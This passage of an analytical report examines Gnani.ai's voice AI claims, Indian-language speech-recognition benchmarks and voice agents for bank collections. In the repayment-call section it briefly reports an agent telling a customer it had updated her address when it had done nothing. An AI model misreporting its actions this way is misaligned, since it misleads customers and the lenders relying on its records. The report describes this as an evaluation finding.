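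The company called the model a research preview, which usually means an early version for trial use with no promise of reliability. The Mainstream described it as closed. Gnani.ai has not released the weights (the parameter values that others would need to run the model themselves), a technical paper, or any test scores. It also has not described the encoder or compared the model with its own cascade, which it could easily have done. The Prisma page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, covers only speech-to-text and text-to-speech, both of which run on Gnani.ai's servers.

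The name "VoiceOS" adds to the confusion. In *Gnani.ai Launches Vachana STT, a Foundational Indic Speech-to-Text Model* (2025), the company used it for a whole product roadmap, with a transcriber as the first public release. The day after the summit launch, *Gnani.ai launches multilingual speech model Vachana STT as India pushes sovereign AI* (Padmanabhan, 2026) again described Inya VoiceOS as a stack of models that included the transcriber. A client who buys a product called VoiceOS may therefore be getting a cascade.

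### The model of October 2024

Gnani.ai had presented an earlier model in this way before Inya VoiceOS. A press release published in The Week, *Voice AI Revolution Gnani.ai Launches Voice-to-Voice Language Model* (2024), announced a "speech-to-speech" large language model that supported 14 languages and handled 10 million calls a day for more than 150 companies, but gave no parameter count. The company's own copy, *Groundbreaking LLM for Speech Automation Supports 14 Languages* (2024), is dated 9 October 2024, two weeks before The Week's version. Gnani.ai revised its copy in March 2025, raising the daily volume to 30 million interactions but leaving the number of client companies at 150.

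If a voice-to-voice model was already handling all those calls in 2024, it is hard to see why the company would present a smaller-scale research preview as a breakthrough 16 months later. The 2024 release is more consistent with a cascade or a partly merged system. In it, the company credited NVIDIA's Riva, a toolkit for speech recognition and synthesis, and promised near-perfect transcription accuracy. It also gave a delay of 250 milliseconds from "first token to speech". In a cascade, that would naturally mean the time from the language model's first token to the first sound, which is only one stage of a turn.

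Later reports on the company's traffic support this reading. In December 2025, SiliconIndia's *Gnani.ai Unveils Indigenous Speech-to-Text Model Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the company's new transcriber was processing about 10 million calls a day, the same volume the 2024 release had attributed to the speech-to-speech model. Two months later, Business Today reported that Gnani.ai was serving its 200 or more customers on "legacy systems". Some of the transcription may have been for analysing recorded calls, but the company's main business in early 2026 almost certainly ran on cascades.

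### The 14-billion-parameter model

The larger model that Gnani.ai agreed to build for the IndiaAI Mission would have 14 billion parameters. SiliconIndia reported in December 2025 that the company was working on it. The February launch release called it "upcoming", and *Gnani.ai launches 5-billion-parameter voice AI model under IndiaAI Mission* (Padmanabhan, 2026) described it as planned.

Six weeks later, in his article on the funding round, Padmanabhan listed "a proprietary 14 billion-parameter speech-to-speech model" among what the company had already built. But in the same article Gopalan said, "We are building a voice-to-voice LLM." Outlook Business' *Voice AI Firm Gnani.ai Secures $10Mn Funding for Global Expansion* also still called the larger model upcoming. The model was probably unfinished when Aavishkaar invested, and listing it as built looks like a mistake, though the company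 may have had a trained version that it didn't consider ready.

In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that five of the 20 model proposals it was supporting had led to public releases. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* gives sizes for Sarvam AI's models but lists Gnani.ai's entry only as a "speech-to-speech model", so it could refer to either the 5-billion-parameter preview or the larger model.

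No launch of the 14-billion-parameter model was public by early December 2026. In late November, Gnani.ai's documentation index covered speech-to-text, text-to-speech, voice cloning and tools for building agents, but listed no voice-to-voice product, not even under Warp, the newer name for that line. Gnani.ai could be offering such a model privately to large clients, who don't need a public manual. Its public releases since the funding round have improved the separate parts of the cascade, with Prisma and Timbre both reaching version 3.0 by November.

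## How accurately the software recognises Indian languages

Every later stage of a cascade works from the transcript, so one transcription error can disrupt the whole call. In February 2026 Sarvam AI said its model had the lowest error rates, and in June Gnani.ai called its new transcriber, Prisma v2.5, the most accurate for India. Both claims can be true, because a transcriber's rank depends on the recordings, the scoring rules and which competitors are included.

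### Counting errors

To score a transcriber, testers compare its output with a reference transcript that people have checked against the recording. They count the words the software replaced (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I), then divide by the number of words in the reference (N). The result is the word error rate, or WER:

WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

Gnani.ai's *How We Benchmark ASR Models* gives an example of how automatic speech recognition (ASR) is scored. A speaker says "aapka loan approved ho gaya hai", Hindi for "your loan has been approved", and the software writes "aapka lone ho nahi gaya hai". It has misspelt "loan", dropped "approved" and added "nahi" ("not"). Three errors in six words give a word error rate (WER) of 50%. WER counts all three equally, although the misspelling is harmless and "nahi" makes the sentence negative.

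The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters:

CER = (substituted + deleted + inserted characters) ÷ characters in the reference

If a Tamil speaker says "avanga" (everyday speech for "they") and the software writes the formal "avargal", the word error rate (WER) for that word is 100%. The character error rate (CER) is 60%, because the software's version differs by three character edits in Tamil script from the spoken word, which has five characters. CER suits the main Dravidian languages, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, because they use one long word where English uses several, and WER counts the whole word as wrong even if only the ending is.

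Neither WER nor CER reflects how serious an error is. *Gnani.ai Launches Prisma v2.5* (2026) gives the example "mereko loan chahiye thees karod rupaye ka. Kab tak milega?", in which a caller asks for a loan of Rs 30 crore and wants to know when it will arrive. A competitor's software transcribed the amount as "theen karod", or Rs 3 crore. That is one wrong word in ten, a WER of 10%, and one wrong letter in 47, a CER of about 2%, but the transcribed amount is Rs 27 crore (nearly $3 million) too low. (Gnani.ai gives the difference as thirty crore, which is the size of the loan.) An error in "mereko", a casual word for "to me", would have produced the same WER but probably done no harm.

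### Why Indian speech is hard to recognise

A phone line that carries 8,000 samples a second can't reproduce frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Much of the hiss in an "s" lies above that, so "thees" loses part of the sound that separates it from "theen". Mobile networks then compress the remaining sound, and many callers have background noise from a street, a shop or a shared room.

Recognition accuracy can vary widely between dialects of the same language. In *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured one model's error rate by district. In Karnataka, Gnani.ai's home state, the rate was 18.2% in Hassan, in the south, and 54.9% in Koppal, in the north. A single figure for Kannada, the state's main language, would hide that gap. Some callers also live far from where their language is commonly spoken. In another test, systems had error rates of 55 to 65% for speakers of Chhattisgarhi,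 a central Indian language close to Hindi, who had moved to Tamil Nadu.

Callers also switch languages within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. *How to Benchmark an STT API on Indian Languages*, Gnani.ai's guide for buyers of speech-to-text (STT), gives a typical line from a lender: "Sir, aapka loan amount disburse ho gaya hai, so please check karo apna account." Software that expects Hindi throughout may transcribe "disburse" as the nearest Hindi word. Software that identifies the language first has to do so again every few words.

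Short answers are hard to recognise because they give the software little context. This is a particular problem for automated calls, where much of what people say is "haan" (yes) or "nahi" (no). *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) found that Amazon's transcriber made errors on 10.5% of words in clips longer than five seconds and 18.7% in clips shorter than two seconds.

### Why it is hard to score

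Indian languages have far more words with two accepted spellings than English does, especially words borrowed from English, Persian and Arabic. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) gives the example of the Hindi for "he went to the doctor", where the reference transcript has "doctor" in Roman letters and the software writes it in Devanagari, the Hindi script. A Hindi reader would accept either, but under ordinary word error rate (WER) this is one error in five words. If the software writes "500" where the reference spells out "five hundred", a correct six-word sentence has a WER of 33%.

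Researchers at AI4Bharat, a language-technology group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, have developed a score that allows for variation in spelling, called the orthographically informed word error rate (OI-WER). *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) describes the method. Testers list every acceptable form of each word in the reference transcript, and a program finds the combination closest to the software's output and counts only the remaining errors. The film star Amitabh Bachchan's name has six accepted forms of the first word and eight of the second, so any of the 48 combinations counts as correct. On recordings in 22 languages, OI-WER was 6.3 points lower than the ordinary word error rate.

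How strictly to judge a transcript is partly a matter of opinion. Gnani.ai objects to transcribers that use a language model to tidy up speech, such as by changing the colloquial Tamil pronoun "avanga" to the formal "avargal", because the result is no longer what the caller said. Voice of India accepts both colloquial and formal variants if a native speaker would take them to mean the same. Either pronoun is fine for a bank that needs to record a payment date, but a bank that has to show a regulator exactly what a borrower said has more reason to agree with Gnani.ai.

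### Prisma v2.5 on public datasets

Gnani.ai tested Prisma v2.5 against Sarvam's Saaras v3, Microsoft's Azure service and the American company ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 on nine languages and eight public datasets. Not every dataset covers every language, which left 49 comparisons. Prisma had the lowest word error rate in 27 of them. By the company's count, it also came first in eight of the nine languages on "real-world and noisy" speech.

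Gnani.ai ran these tests itself on datasets made by independent researchers, though the announcement calls them independent evaluations. Its stated method is reasonable. It sends the same audio to each company's public service, scores the transcript without correcting it, and uses test recordings that it says it kept out of its training data.

The result most relevant to Gnani.ai's customers comes from Gramvaani, a collection of unscripted Hindi from rural and small-town speakers. The table also shows the company's earlier results on the same data, from the buyers' guide, and its measurements of how much noise increases each system's errors.

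| Gnani.ai's own tests | Gnani.ai | Sarvam | Microsoft | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramvaani, earlier models | 26.2% | 26.7% | 29.9% | 37.5% |
| Gramvaani, June 2026 | 22.0% | Not in the summary | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Points added by noise, average of nine languages | 3.6 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 12.2 |

The company's summary of the rural Hindi result leaves out Sarvam, its closest competitor in the earlier round, but Sarvam's score was probably about 26%. Gnani.ai advertised a "15% lower WER for rural Hindi", and Prisma's 22.0% is 15% lower than about 25.9%, which is close to Sarvam's earlier 26.7%. The claim doesn't fit Microsoft or ElevenLabs, because Prisma's score is 17% lower than Microsoft's and 20% lower than ElevenLabs'. However, the company may have rounded loosely or compared Prisma with something else.

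A lead of four points is useful, but 22% is still a high error rate. If errors were independent, only about one ten-word sentence in 12 would be transcribed correctly. The real share is higher, because errors cluster in bad recordings and some are only spelling differences. Gnani.ai's own guide suggests aiming for an error rate below 12% for Hindi phone calls. Many city callers will be easier to understand than Gramvaani's speakers, but Gopalan has said most of the company's work is in smaller cities.

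In Gnani.ai's own tests, noise raised the word error rate of its Prisma model by an average of 3.6 percentage points, one point more than Sarvam's model. ElevenLabs' model deteriorated badly, but Sarvam's result doesn't support the company's claim that "competing models collapse" when audio degrades. Prisma's error rate in Hindi rose only from 7.6% to 7.9%, so its increase in the other eight languages must have averaged about four points.

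Those figures come from Kathbath, a set of recordings in 12 languages, and a copy of it with noise added. According to the Prisma announcement, these two datasets are the most representative of real use, but according to the buyers' guide, a score on the clean version does not reliably predict accuracy on a client's calls. The guide is closer to the truth. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026), which introduced a competing speech model, describes Kathbath as read speech, along with three more of Gnani.ai's eight datasets: Google's FLEURS, Mozilla's CommonVoice and the studio recordings of IndicTTS. Including the noisy copy of Kathbath, five of the eight datasets consist mostly of people reading prepared sentences aloud, and a count of wins gives studio recordings the same weight as villagers' calls on bad lines.

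Gnani.ai also claimed an 18% lower word error rate (WER) across the Dravidian languages, though it argued in the same announcement that WER is "structurally broken" for them. It prefers character error rate (CER) for these languages and reports leading on that measure in all four. That preference is defensible, but it means the 18% figure should carry little weight.

None of the public results covers code-switching properly. The company's account of its methods describes the datasets as mostly monolingual and leaves mixed speech to a separate test. The buyers' guide gives Gnani.ai an error rate of 9% on phone calls that mix Hindi and English, against 11 to 14% for other Indian models and 14 to 16% for global ones. The figures come from contact-centre recordings that nobody else can obtain. If the calls came from Gnani.ai's existing clients, its software had probably been trained on similar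 ones.

The same guide contains a good warning about results like these: "Vendors benchmark on datasets that show their systems at their best."

### How much speech, and how many languages

Gnani.ai launched Vachana, Prisma's predecessor, in December 2025. *Gnani.ai Launches Vachana STT* (Wilson, 2025) reported that the model was trained on more than one million hours of audio. Its Hugging Face page, *Gnani Vachana*, later gave the company's usual figure of more than 14 million hours. Gnani.ai has not explained the difference. Vachana may have learned from 14 million hours of raw audio, of which one million had transcripts, since modern systems can learn from audio with or without them.

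The larger number supports Gnani.ai's claim to have 14 times as much Indian speech as any competitor. Sarvam has reported more than one million hours for Saaras v3, so the ratio is right if both companies are counting the same thing. If so, a lead of about four points on rural Hindi is a modest gain from so much extra data.

The Prisma announcement lists 12 languages, while *Gnani Prisma v2.5* lists ten, plus mixed Hindi and English. The buyers' guide also lists 12, and the company's regular tests cover all of them except Assamese and English, so those two are probably the difference. Prisma's published results cover nine languages.

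### Voice of India

Josh Talks, an Indian media platform, and AI4Bharat published Voice of India, a speech recognition test that Gnani.ai did not run, in April 2026. Josh Talks recruited 36,691 people to hold unscripted conversations in pairs on everyday topics, many of them on cheap phones with poor connections. The 536 hours of recordings cover 15 languages and 675 districts, and each region's share reflects its population. Most of the audio is private, so developers can't train on it. The test measures accuracy using OI-WER.

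Josh Talks counts 16 models in the test, and the paper by Bhogale and colleagues lists 14. The paper reports the following error rates for five of the models in five languages.

| OI-WER, April 2026 | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu | Bhojpuri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Audio | 5.0% | 6.1% | 14.2% | 18.2% | 20.9% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0% | 8.5% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 18.4% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 7.7% | 10.0% | 20.4% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
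| AI4Bharat IndicConformer | 8.2% | 10.7% | 19.9% | 23.7% | 35.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Transcribe | 33.9% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 69.3% | 49.0% |

Sarvam Audio led in 12 of the 15 languages in the paper's table, including a tie with Sarvam's older model, although the paper's text gives the total as 13. Gemini led in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, and IndicConformer beat Sarvam Audio by a tenth of a point in Maithili. Across India, average error rates ranged from about 4% in Nainital, in the Himalayan foothills, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala.

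The benchmark has weaknesses. Josh Talks credits native-speaking linguists with building the lists of accepted spellings, but according to the paper, Google's Gemini 3 Flash drafted and pruned the lists, and people reviewed disputed cases. A Google model therefore helped set the marking scheme for a test that includes Google models. IndicConformer supplied the first draft of the transcripts in four languages, including Maithili, the only one it won. Neither weakness favours Sarvam, so its lead is probably real. Gnani.ai could be at a slight disadvantage if it joined, because the lists drew on outputs from the models already in the test.

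Gnani.ai was not in the April table, nor was it among the 13 systems compared in August by Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026). Saaras v3, the model Gnani.ai had claimed in June to beat, had the lowest error rate in 11 of 14 languages, with 3.8% in Hindi. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) reports that the organisers widened Voice of India in August into a general platform for testing AI in Indian conditions. No Gnani.ai result had appeared by early December.

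The August scores are not directly comparable with April's. IndicConformer, an open model that anyone can download, was listed under the same name both times, but its Hindi error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.5%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 6.0% to 4.7%. The organisers most likely changed the scoring, for example by accepting more spellings, so part of Sarvam's apparent improvement from 5.0% to 3.8% did not come from a better model.

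Any developer can ask for a private evaluation. Gnani.ai may not have asked, the organisers may not have thought to include it, or the company may have taken the test and not published the result. Its absence is only weak evidence of poor accuracy, but it leaves the company's most important claim without the most obvious outside check.

One outside test did include the company. Humyn Labs' *BRIDGE Report*, also from April 2026, gave Vachana v3 a WER of 35.6%, placing it 11th of 14, while Saaras v3 scored 18.9%. But Vachana's average appears to be based on four recordings, compared with 85 for Saaras and 331 for ElevenLabs. Each recording is a whole conversation, so Vachana was tested on many sentences but at most eight speakers. The systems were also not all tested on the same audio, so the result is weak evidence against Gnani.ai.

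### Why the order changes from test to test

Josh Talks compared six models' Tamil error rates on Voice of India and on FLEURS, a test in which people read out sentences from Wikipedia. Sarvam Audio's error rate was 14.2% on both. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 11.4% on FLEURS to 15.7% on Voice of India, and GPT-4o Transcribe's rose from 18.6% to 64.2%. Among the six, Sarvam moved from fourth to first and the other five stayed in the same order. Josh Talks describes a general reshuffle in which several models dropped three or four places, but it ranked them among six systems on FLEURS and among a larger group on Voice of India.

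Josh Talks mostly blames overfitting, which happens when developers tune a model to a particular test until its score no longer reflects general ability. Even honest developers can overfit to a public test, either by trying dozens of versions and keeping the one that scores best or by collecting training data that happens to contain the test sentences. A private test prevents both.

The tests also differ in that FLEURS uses carefully read sentences while the other uses phone conversations, and they score spelling differently. A model that had never seen FLEURS could therefore still do better on it. GPT-4o's sharp drop in Tamil looks more like a failure to handle casual phone speech than the loss of an advantage from memorising Wikipedia sentences. The comparison shows that FLEURS is a poor guide to accuracy on phone calls, but not how much of the gap is due to overfitting.

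Specialised vocabulary can reverse the ranking again. On medical speech in Hindi, *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) reports a WER of 18.5% for Gemini and 39.0% for Sarvam, although it tested older versions than those in Voice of India. On farming speech, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) reports that Google's transcriber did best in Telugu and Microsoft's did best in Odia, each ahead of Sarvam's model.

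Bhogale and colleagues tested ten systems for Vimarsha, a 22-language benchmark published in September 2026. They used the same scoring for two sets of recordings, one of people recorded in the field and one of difficult clips from internet videos. Amazon's error rate rose from 12.2% on the field recordings to 36.8% on the clips, while Sarvam's models kept their rankings better. Saaras, which often handles phone calls, had an error rate above 80% on clips with a telephone ringing in the background, compared with less than 30% for others. IndicConformer came first on both sets, but it had an advantage because AI4Bharat made both the model and the test, and the field recordings followed the same procedure as the dataset released with the model. Two of the six researchers work at Sarvam, whose models came close behind. Gnani.ai was again not among the systems tested.

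### Two companies in first place

Sarvam has made its own claims in much the same way as Gnani.ai. Shivam reported the first in *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI*, and the newest is in Business Standard's *Sarvam AI Saaras V4* (2026).

| Model | Test | Claimed result | Other company included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam Saaras V3, February 2026 | IndicVoices, ten most popular languages | Lowest WER, about 19.3% | No |
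| Gnani.ai Prisma v2.5, June 2026 | Eight public datasets, nine languages | First in 27 of 49 comparisons | Yes, Saaras v3 |
| Sarvam Saaras V4, September 2026 | Company evaluations, including the public Vistaar benchmark | Best in all 22 languages | Not reported |

Each company ran its own tests on data it chose. IndicVoices, which Sarvam used in February, was not among Gnani.ai's eight datasets. The claims also concern different models, since Saaras V4 came out after Gnani.ai's June results and Prisma had reached version 3.0 by November. Gnani.ai deserves some credit for including its strongest Indian competitor in its tests.

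There is no sensible way to estimate Prisma's score on Voice of India from its 22.0% error rate on Gnani.ai's Gramvaani test, because Microsoft and ElevenLabs ranked in a different order on the two tests. Microsoft had a lower error rate than ElevenLabs on Gramvaani (26.4% against 27.5%) but a higher one on the Hindi recordings in Voice of India's August round (7.6% against 5.9%).

The outside evidence favours Sarvam for ordinary conversation, because its models did best on private audio under rules Sarvam didn't set. Gnani.ai may well be better on rural Hindi or calls about loans, where it has years of experience, but so far only its own tests support that.

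Testing on a few hundred of its own calls would help a bank choose between them more than a league table would. Gnani.ai's guide recommends 200 to 500 clips per language, taken from real calls and transcribed by native speakers, with a separate check on amounts, product names and account numbers. That check would catch "theen karod". Voice of India wouldn't single it out, because its overall score gives a loan amount no more weight than any other word. In April, Josh Talks still listed separate tests for finance and for numbers among its plans.

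## AI agents for banks and insurers: what they do and what they achieve

Gnani.ai's main product for lenders and insurers is software that handles a whole customer call. It reaches a customer, works out what they want and acts on it. Transcription is only the first stage. The company calls this software "agentic", a word that vendors use for several different things.

### What counts as an agent

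In an AI agent, the model uses the result of each step to choose the next one. It can use other programs, called tools, such as one that sends a payment link.

With a recorded menu, the caller picks every step. A scripted bot understands speech but follows a preset route. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bot of this kind that a Chinese online lender used to chase late payments. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt, usually asked for payment within two hours, and sorted the answer into one of seven categories, such as asking for more time or claiming to have paid already. If the answer fitted no category, perhaps because the borrower was shouting, the bot moved to its closing words. An AI agent could ask the borrower what was wrong, but it could also say something the lender had not approved.

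Other software only assists human staff, for example by suggesting answers while a worker runs the conversation. The Chinese internet company Alibaba tried an arrangement in between in August 2024, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Customer service workers supervised an AI agent as it handled some text chats, and they handled the rest themselves.

Gnani.ai's platform for building agents is called Inya. The launch announcement, published by SMEStreet as *Gnani.ai Launches Inya.ai No-Code Agentic AI Platform*, lists uses including payment reminders, sales follow-ups and identifying likely buyers. A cautious bank could presumably use the platform to build an agent that does little more than follow a script, so knowing that a bank uses Inya isn't enough to tell how much freedom it gives the software.

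### One repayment call

Suppose a lender has Inya call a borrower whose Rs 4,000 instalment is 12 days late. She has offered to pay Rs 2,000 on Friday.

The software first has to confirm that it is talking to her, usually by asking for her name and a detail such as her date of birth. If the check is too loose, the software may tell her brother about her debt, but it shuts her out if it mishears the date. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents and found that identity checks were the main bottleneck. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and the rest of the call could not go ahead.

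Next, the agent looks up the account. The lender's record may be out of date if the borrower paid that morning, or the model may output an amount that isn't in the record. An ordinary program can prevent the second error by copying the amount from the record into the sentence.

The lender sets the limits of the negotiation in advance. It might allow half the instalment now and the rest within ten days, but no fee waivers. Her offer is within those limits. If she had pleaded for more, the model might have given way. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) that such models tend to concede too much. A separate program that rejects any offer outside the limits is safer than instructing the model to stay within them.

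The agent then records her promise as an amount and a date. It may record the wrong day, or tell her it has made a note when it hasn't. In one of Ray and colleagues' tests, an agent told a customer it had updated her shipping address when it had taken no action. Software can also record promises that nobody made. The assistant who read 200 transcripts from the Chinese lender for Choi and colleagues agreed with 84 of the 100 promises the bot had recorded.

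Since February 2026, Gnani.ai has also offered to collect payments during calls, through a partnership with the Indian payments company Razorpay. The agent can send a payment link or a request over UPI, India's instant bank-transfer system, and check whether the payment has gone through, according to The Paypers' *Gnani.ai and Razorpay launch AI voice payment collections platform* (2026). If the agent misheard the amount, it would request the wrong sum, though the customer could still refuse to pay.

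If she disputes the debt, becomes distressed or asks for a person, the agent should transfer the call with a summary. It may transfer her too late, or the summary may omit that she has already explained the dispute twice. A lender that bought the software to save on staff also has a reason to limit transfers.

### Keeping an agent to the lender's procedure

A model can understand a borrower well and still do things in the wrong order, such as mentioning the debt before checking who is on the line. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn measured understanding and correct ordering separately in *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (2026), using a Thai debt-collection agent built by their employer, Amity. The agent can speak only sentences the lender has approved, so it can't invent a threat or a discount, but it can still choose the wrong sentence.

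Before training, their 9-billion-parameter model passed at least 97% of checks on whether it had responded correctly to what the caller said, but only 67 to 71% of checks on whether it had followed the lender's procedure, such as using the required tools and closing the call under the right code. The team then trained it on 2,506 conversations that followed 297 randomly varied procedures. Afterwards, it handled 40 of 43 test calls correctly from start to finish, up from 15, on procedures it had not seen before. A model three times the size, without this training, handled 37 correctly.

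Real borrowers would be harder to handle than the test callers, who followed fixed scripts. The researchers also used the same written procedure to train the model and to mark its answers, so a mistake in the procedure could go unnoticed. They found 11 such mistakes, and their scoring could not detect three of them. In a typical procedure, software could check only eight of the 35 rules.

A fluent demonstration gives a bank little evidence that an agent is compliant, so the bank needs to test the agent on its own procedure and retest it whenever that procedure changes.

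### Thirty million interactions a day

Gnani.ai claims to handle more than 30 million voice interactions a day, a figure Outlook Business repeated in its report on the funding. That is about 11 billion a year, which works out to seven or eight for every person in India.

The company reports its volume sometimes in calls and sometimes in interactions. In its October 2024 press release in The Week, it claimed both that its model "can handle" 10 million interactions a day and that the model was already handling 10 million calls a day. In late February 2026, alongside the Razorpay partnership, it again reported more than 10 million calls a day. A month later, in the funding announcement, it reported 30 million interactions a day. Traffic is unlikely to have tripled in a month, and the company had already used the larger figure in March 2025. If both numbers are right, an average call contains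 about three interactions.

Revenue offers another check. October 2024 was in the middle of FY25, so 10 million is a reasonable guess at the daily average for that year. Dividing the year's revenue by the number of calls gives:

Rs 53.87 crore ÷ (10 million × 365) = Rs 0.148, or about 15 paise a call

Fifteen paise (0.15 rupees) is an upper limit if the call count is right, because some of the revenue presumably came from other products, such as voice biometrics. With 30 million calls a day, the figure would be 5 paise.

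Sarvam AI launched its voice agents in August 2024 at an advertised price from Re 1 a minute. At that price, 15 paise buys nine seconds, barely enough for a borrower to confirm her name. Large clients get discounts and may pay for phone lines separately, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Unanswered calls could explain it. Borrowers answered only about 14% of the Chinese bot's calls on the first day of contact, and each borrower's first answered call lasted 28 seconds on average. If Gnani.ai's 10 million were calls dialled, and Indians answered at the same rate, its revenue would be about Rs 1.08 per answered call, or Rs 2.30 a minute, which is a believable price. Gnani.ai would then have about 1.4 million conversations a day, which is still a large business but a small fraction of 30 million.

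The count may also include recordings of human staff that the software analysed afterwards, or single exchanges within a call. *Banking & NBFC*, a Gnani.ai web page for banks and non-bank financial companies, reports more than 50 million automated support conversations, apparently as a running total. At 30 million a day, the company would pass that number in two days, so support must be a tiny part of the traffic unless the page is old or the two counts use different units.

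The same page lists more than 80 million loan accounts and a loan book of $12 billion. If the two figures cover the same loans, the average is about $150 per account. Lenders can't spend much of a collector's time on debts that small, so they have a strong reason to want very cheap calls.

### Whether automated collectors work

Choi and colleagues first compared the Chinese lender's bot with human collectors in a randomised experiment. Each month the lender took a random tenth of its larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time, and split them in half. People made the calls for one half throughout. The bot made the calls for the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth.

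By the fifth day, the lender had collected about 38% of the overdue money in the bot's half and 50% in the other. The gap of 12 percentage points shrank to 2 by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but was still 0.7 after a year. Borrowers who had first heard from the bot were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment.

The second comparison used the lender's limit of 300 yuan (about $42). The bot permanently handled nearly all debts up to that amount, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and just below the limit were otherwise alike. After a month, the share of overdue money collected was 9 percentage points lower for the bot than for people, and after a year it was about 5 points lower.

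This seems to be partly because borrowers are less likely to promise the bot that they will pay, and less likely to keep the promise if they do. On the first call they answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the bot than with a person. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because human collectors also called more often and put more pressure on relatives and colleagues. But the bot was already behind on the first day of contact, when neither the bot nor the human collectors called relatives much, and differences in when calls were made explained little of the gap.

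The bot cost less than human collectors, but even after subtracting their pay, it did worse than people on larger debts and about as well on small ones. This calculation favours the bot by omitting the cost of developing the software, and favours people by omitting the cost of recruiting and training them. The small-debt result is the relevant one for many of Gnani.ai's clients, if their loans really average $150.

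The bot, from 2021 and 2022, followed scripts and had an obviously synthetic voice. An agent built on a language model should handle excuses and questions much better. But it may not fix the problem of broken promises if people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. Taking payment during the call is a more direct remedy, because the lender no longer depends on the borrower keeping her word.

### Interviews by voice agents

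A newer voice agent, built on a language model, did better at a different kind of call, the job interview. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with the recruitment company PSG Global Solutions, which was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, reports 67,056 randomised applications, 53,660 of them in the direct comparison of AI and human interviewers.

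Recruiters read or listened to every interview and made every hiring decision. They offered jobs to 9.73% of applicants whom the AI had interviewed and 8.70% of the others. Applicants in the AI group were 17% more likely to get a job and still hold it a month later. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. However, 5% of those it interviewed ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7% of its interviews.

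In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) attribute the gains largely to consistency. The AI followed the same interview structure more closely than human recruiters did, while still adapting to each applicant, and recruiters learned more from its interviews. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, but he and Henkel had registered their plans in advance, and PSG had no part in the analysis.

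Unlike a job applicant, who wants the call to succeed, a late borrower may want it to end. Signing up a customer or taking the details of an insurance claim is more like a job interview, since both sides want complete information. The two studies are stronger evidence for using Gnani.ai's agents in onboarding and customer support than in collections, although lenders buy them for all three.

### Benchmarks of voice agents

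Ray and colleagues work at Sierra, an American company that sells customer service agents, and at Princeton University. Their benchmark has 278 tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms, such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. A simulated caller speaks to the agent over a phone line, and the agent passes only if it leaves the company's database in the right state and gives the caller the required information. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 85% of the tasks when it worked in text. Three voice systems solved 31 to 51% with clear American speech, and 26 to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions.

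In a sample of 48 failures on noisy calls, faulty transcription and faulty reasoning each caused 16, so better speech recognition alone would still leave many calls failing.

The systems have improved quickly. An update, Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, reports that the best score had risen to 67% by April 2026, achieved by a voice model from xAI that reasons before it answers. Newer models have probably improved on that since. A system at that level would still fail about one call in three on tasks of this difficulty, though many calls to a lender are simpler. The benchmark covers only English, and neither version reports results for cascades, so it is more useful for showing where agents fail than for predicting how Inya would score.

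*IndicFDB* (Roy, Banga and colleagues, 2026) tested seven voice systems, none from Gnani.ai, in up to ten languages spoken in India. It measured timing and replies to interruptions, not whether an agent completed a task. In Hindi, OpenAI's GPT Live replied within 0.2 seconds on average but started talking in 38% of the clips in which a speaker had only paused. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live waited through every pause but took 1.4 seconds to reply. A borrower working out when her salary will arrive is likely to pause, so the slower system might serve her better.

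Hugging Face's *A New Framework for Evaluating Voice Agents (EVA)* reports tests of 20 voice systems on 50 airline scenarios. Agents that completed more tasks tended to give callers a worse experience. A bank that judges agents by customer ratings alone could therefore pick one that is pleasant but completes fewer tasks.

### Calls that end and problems that are solved

In call centres, "containment" is the share of calls that never reach a person, and "resolution" is the share in which the customer got what they needed. A contained call may be unresolved because the caller gave up. Suppose 1,000 people call about a wrongly charged late fee and the software transfers 200 of them to a person. Containment is 80%, but if 300 of the other 800 have to call again, the software resolved at most 50% of the calls without a human.

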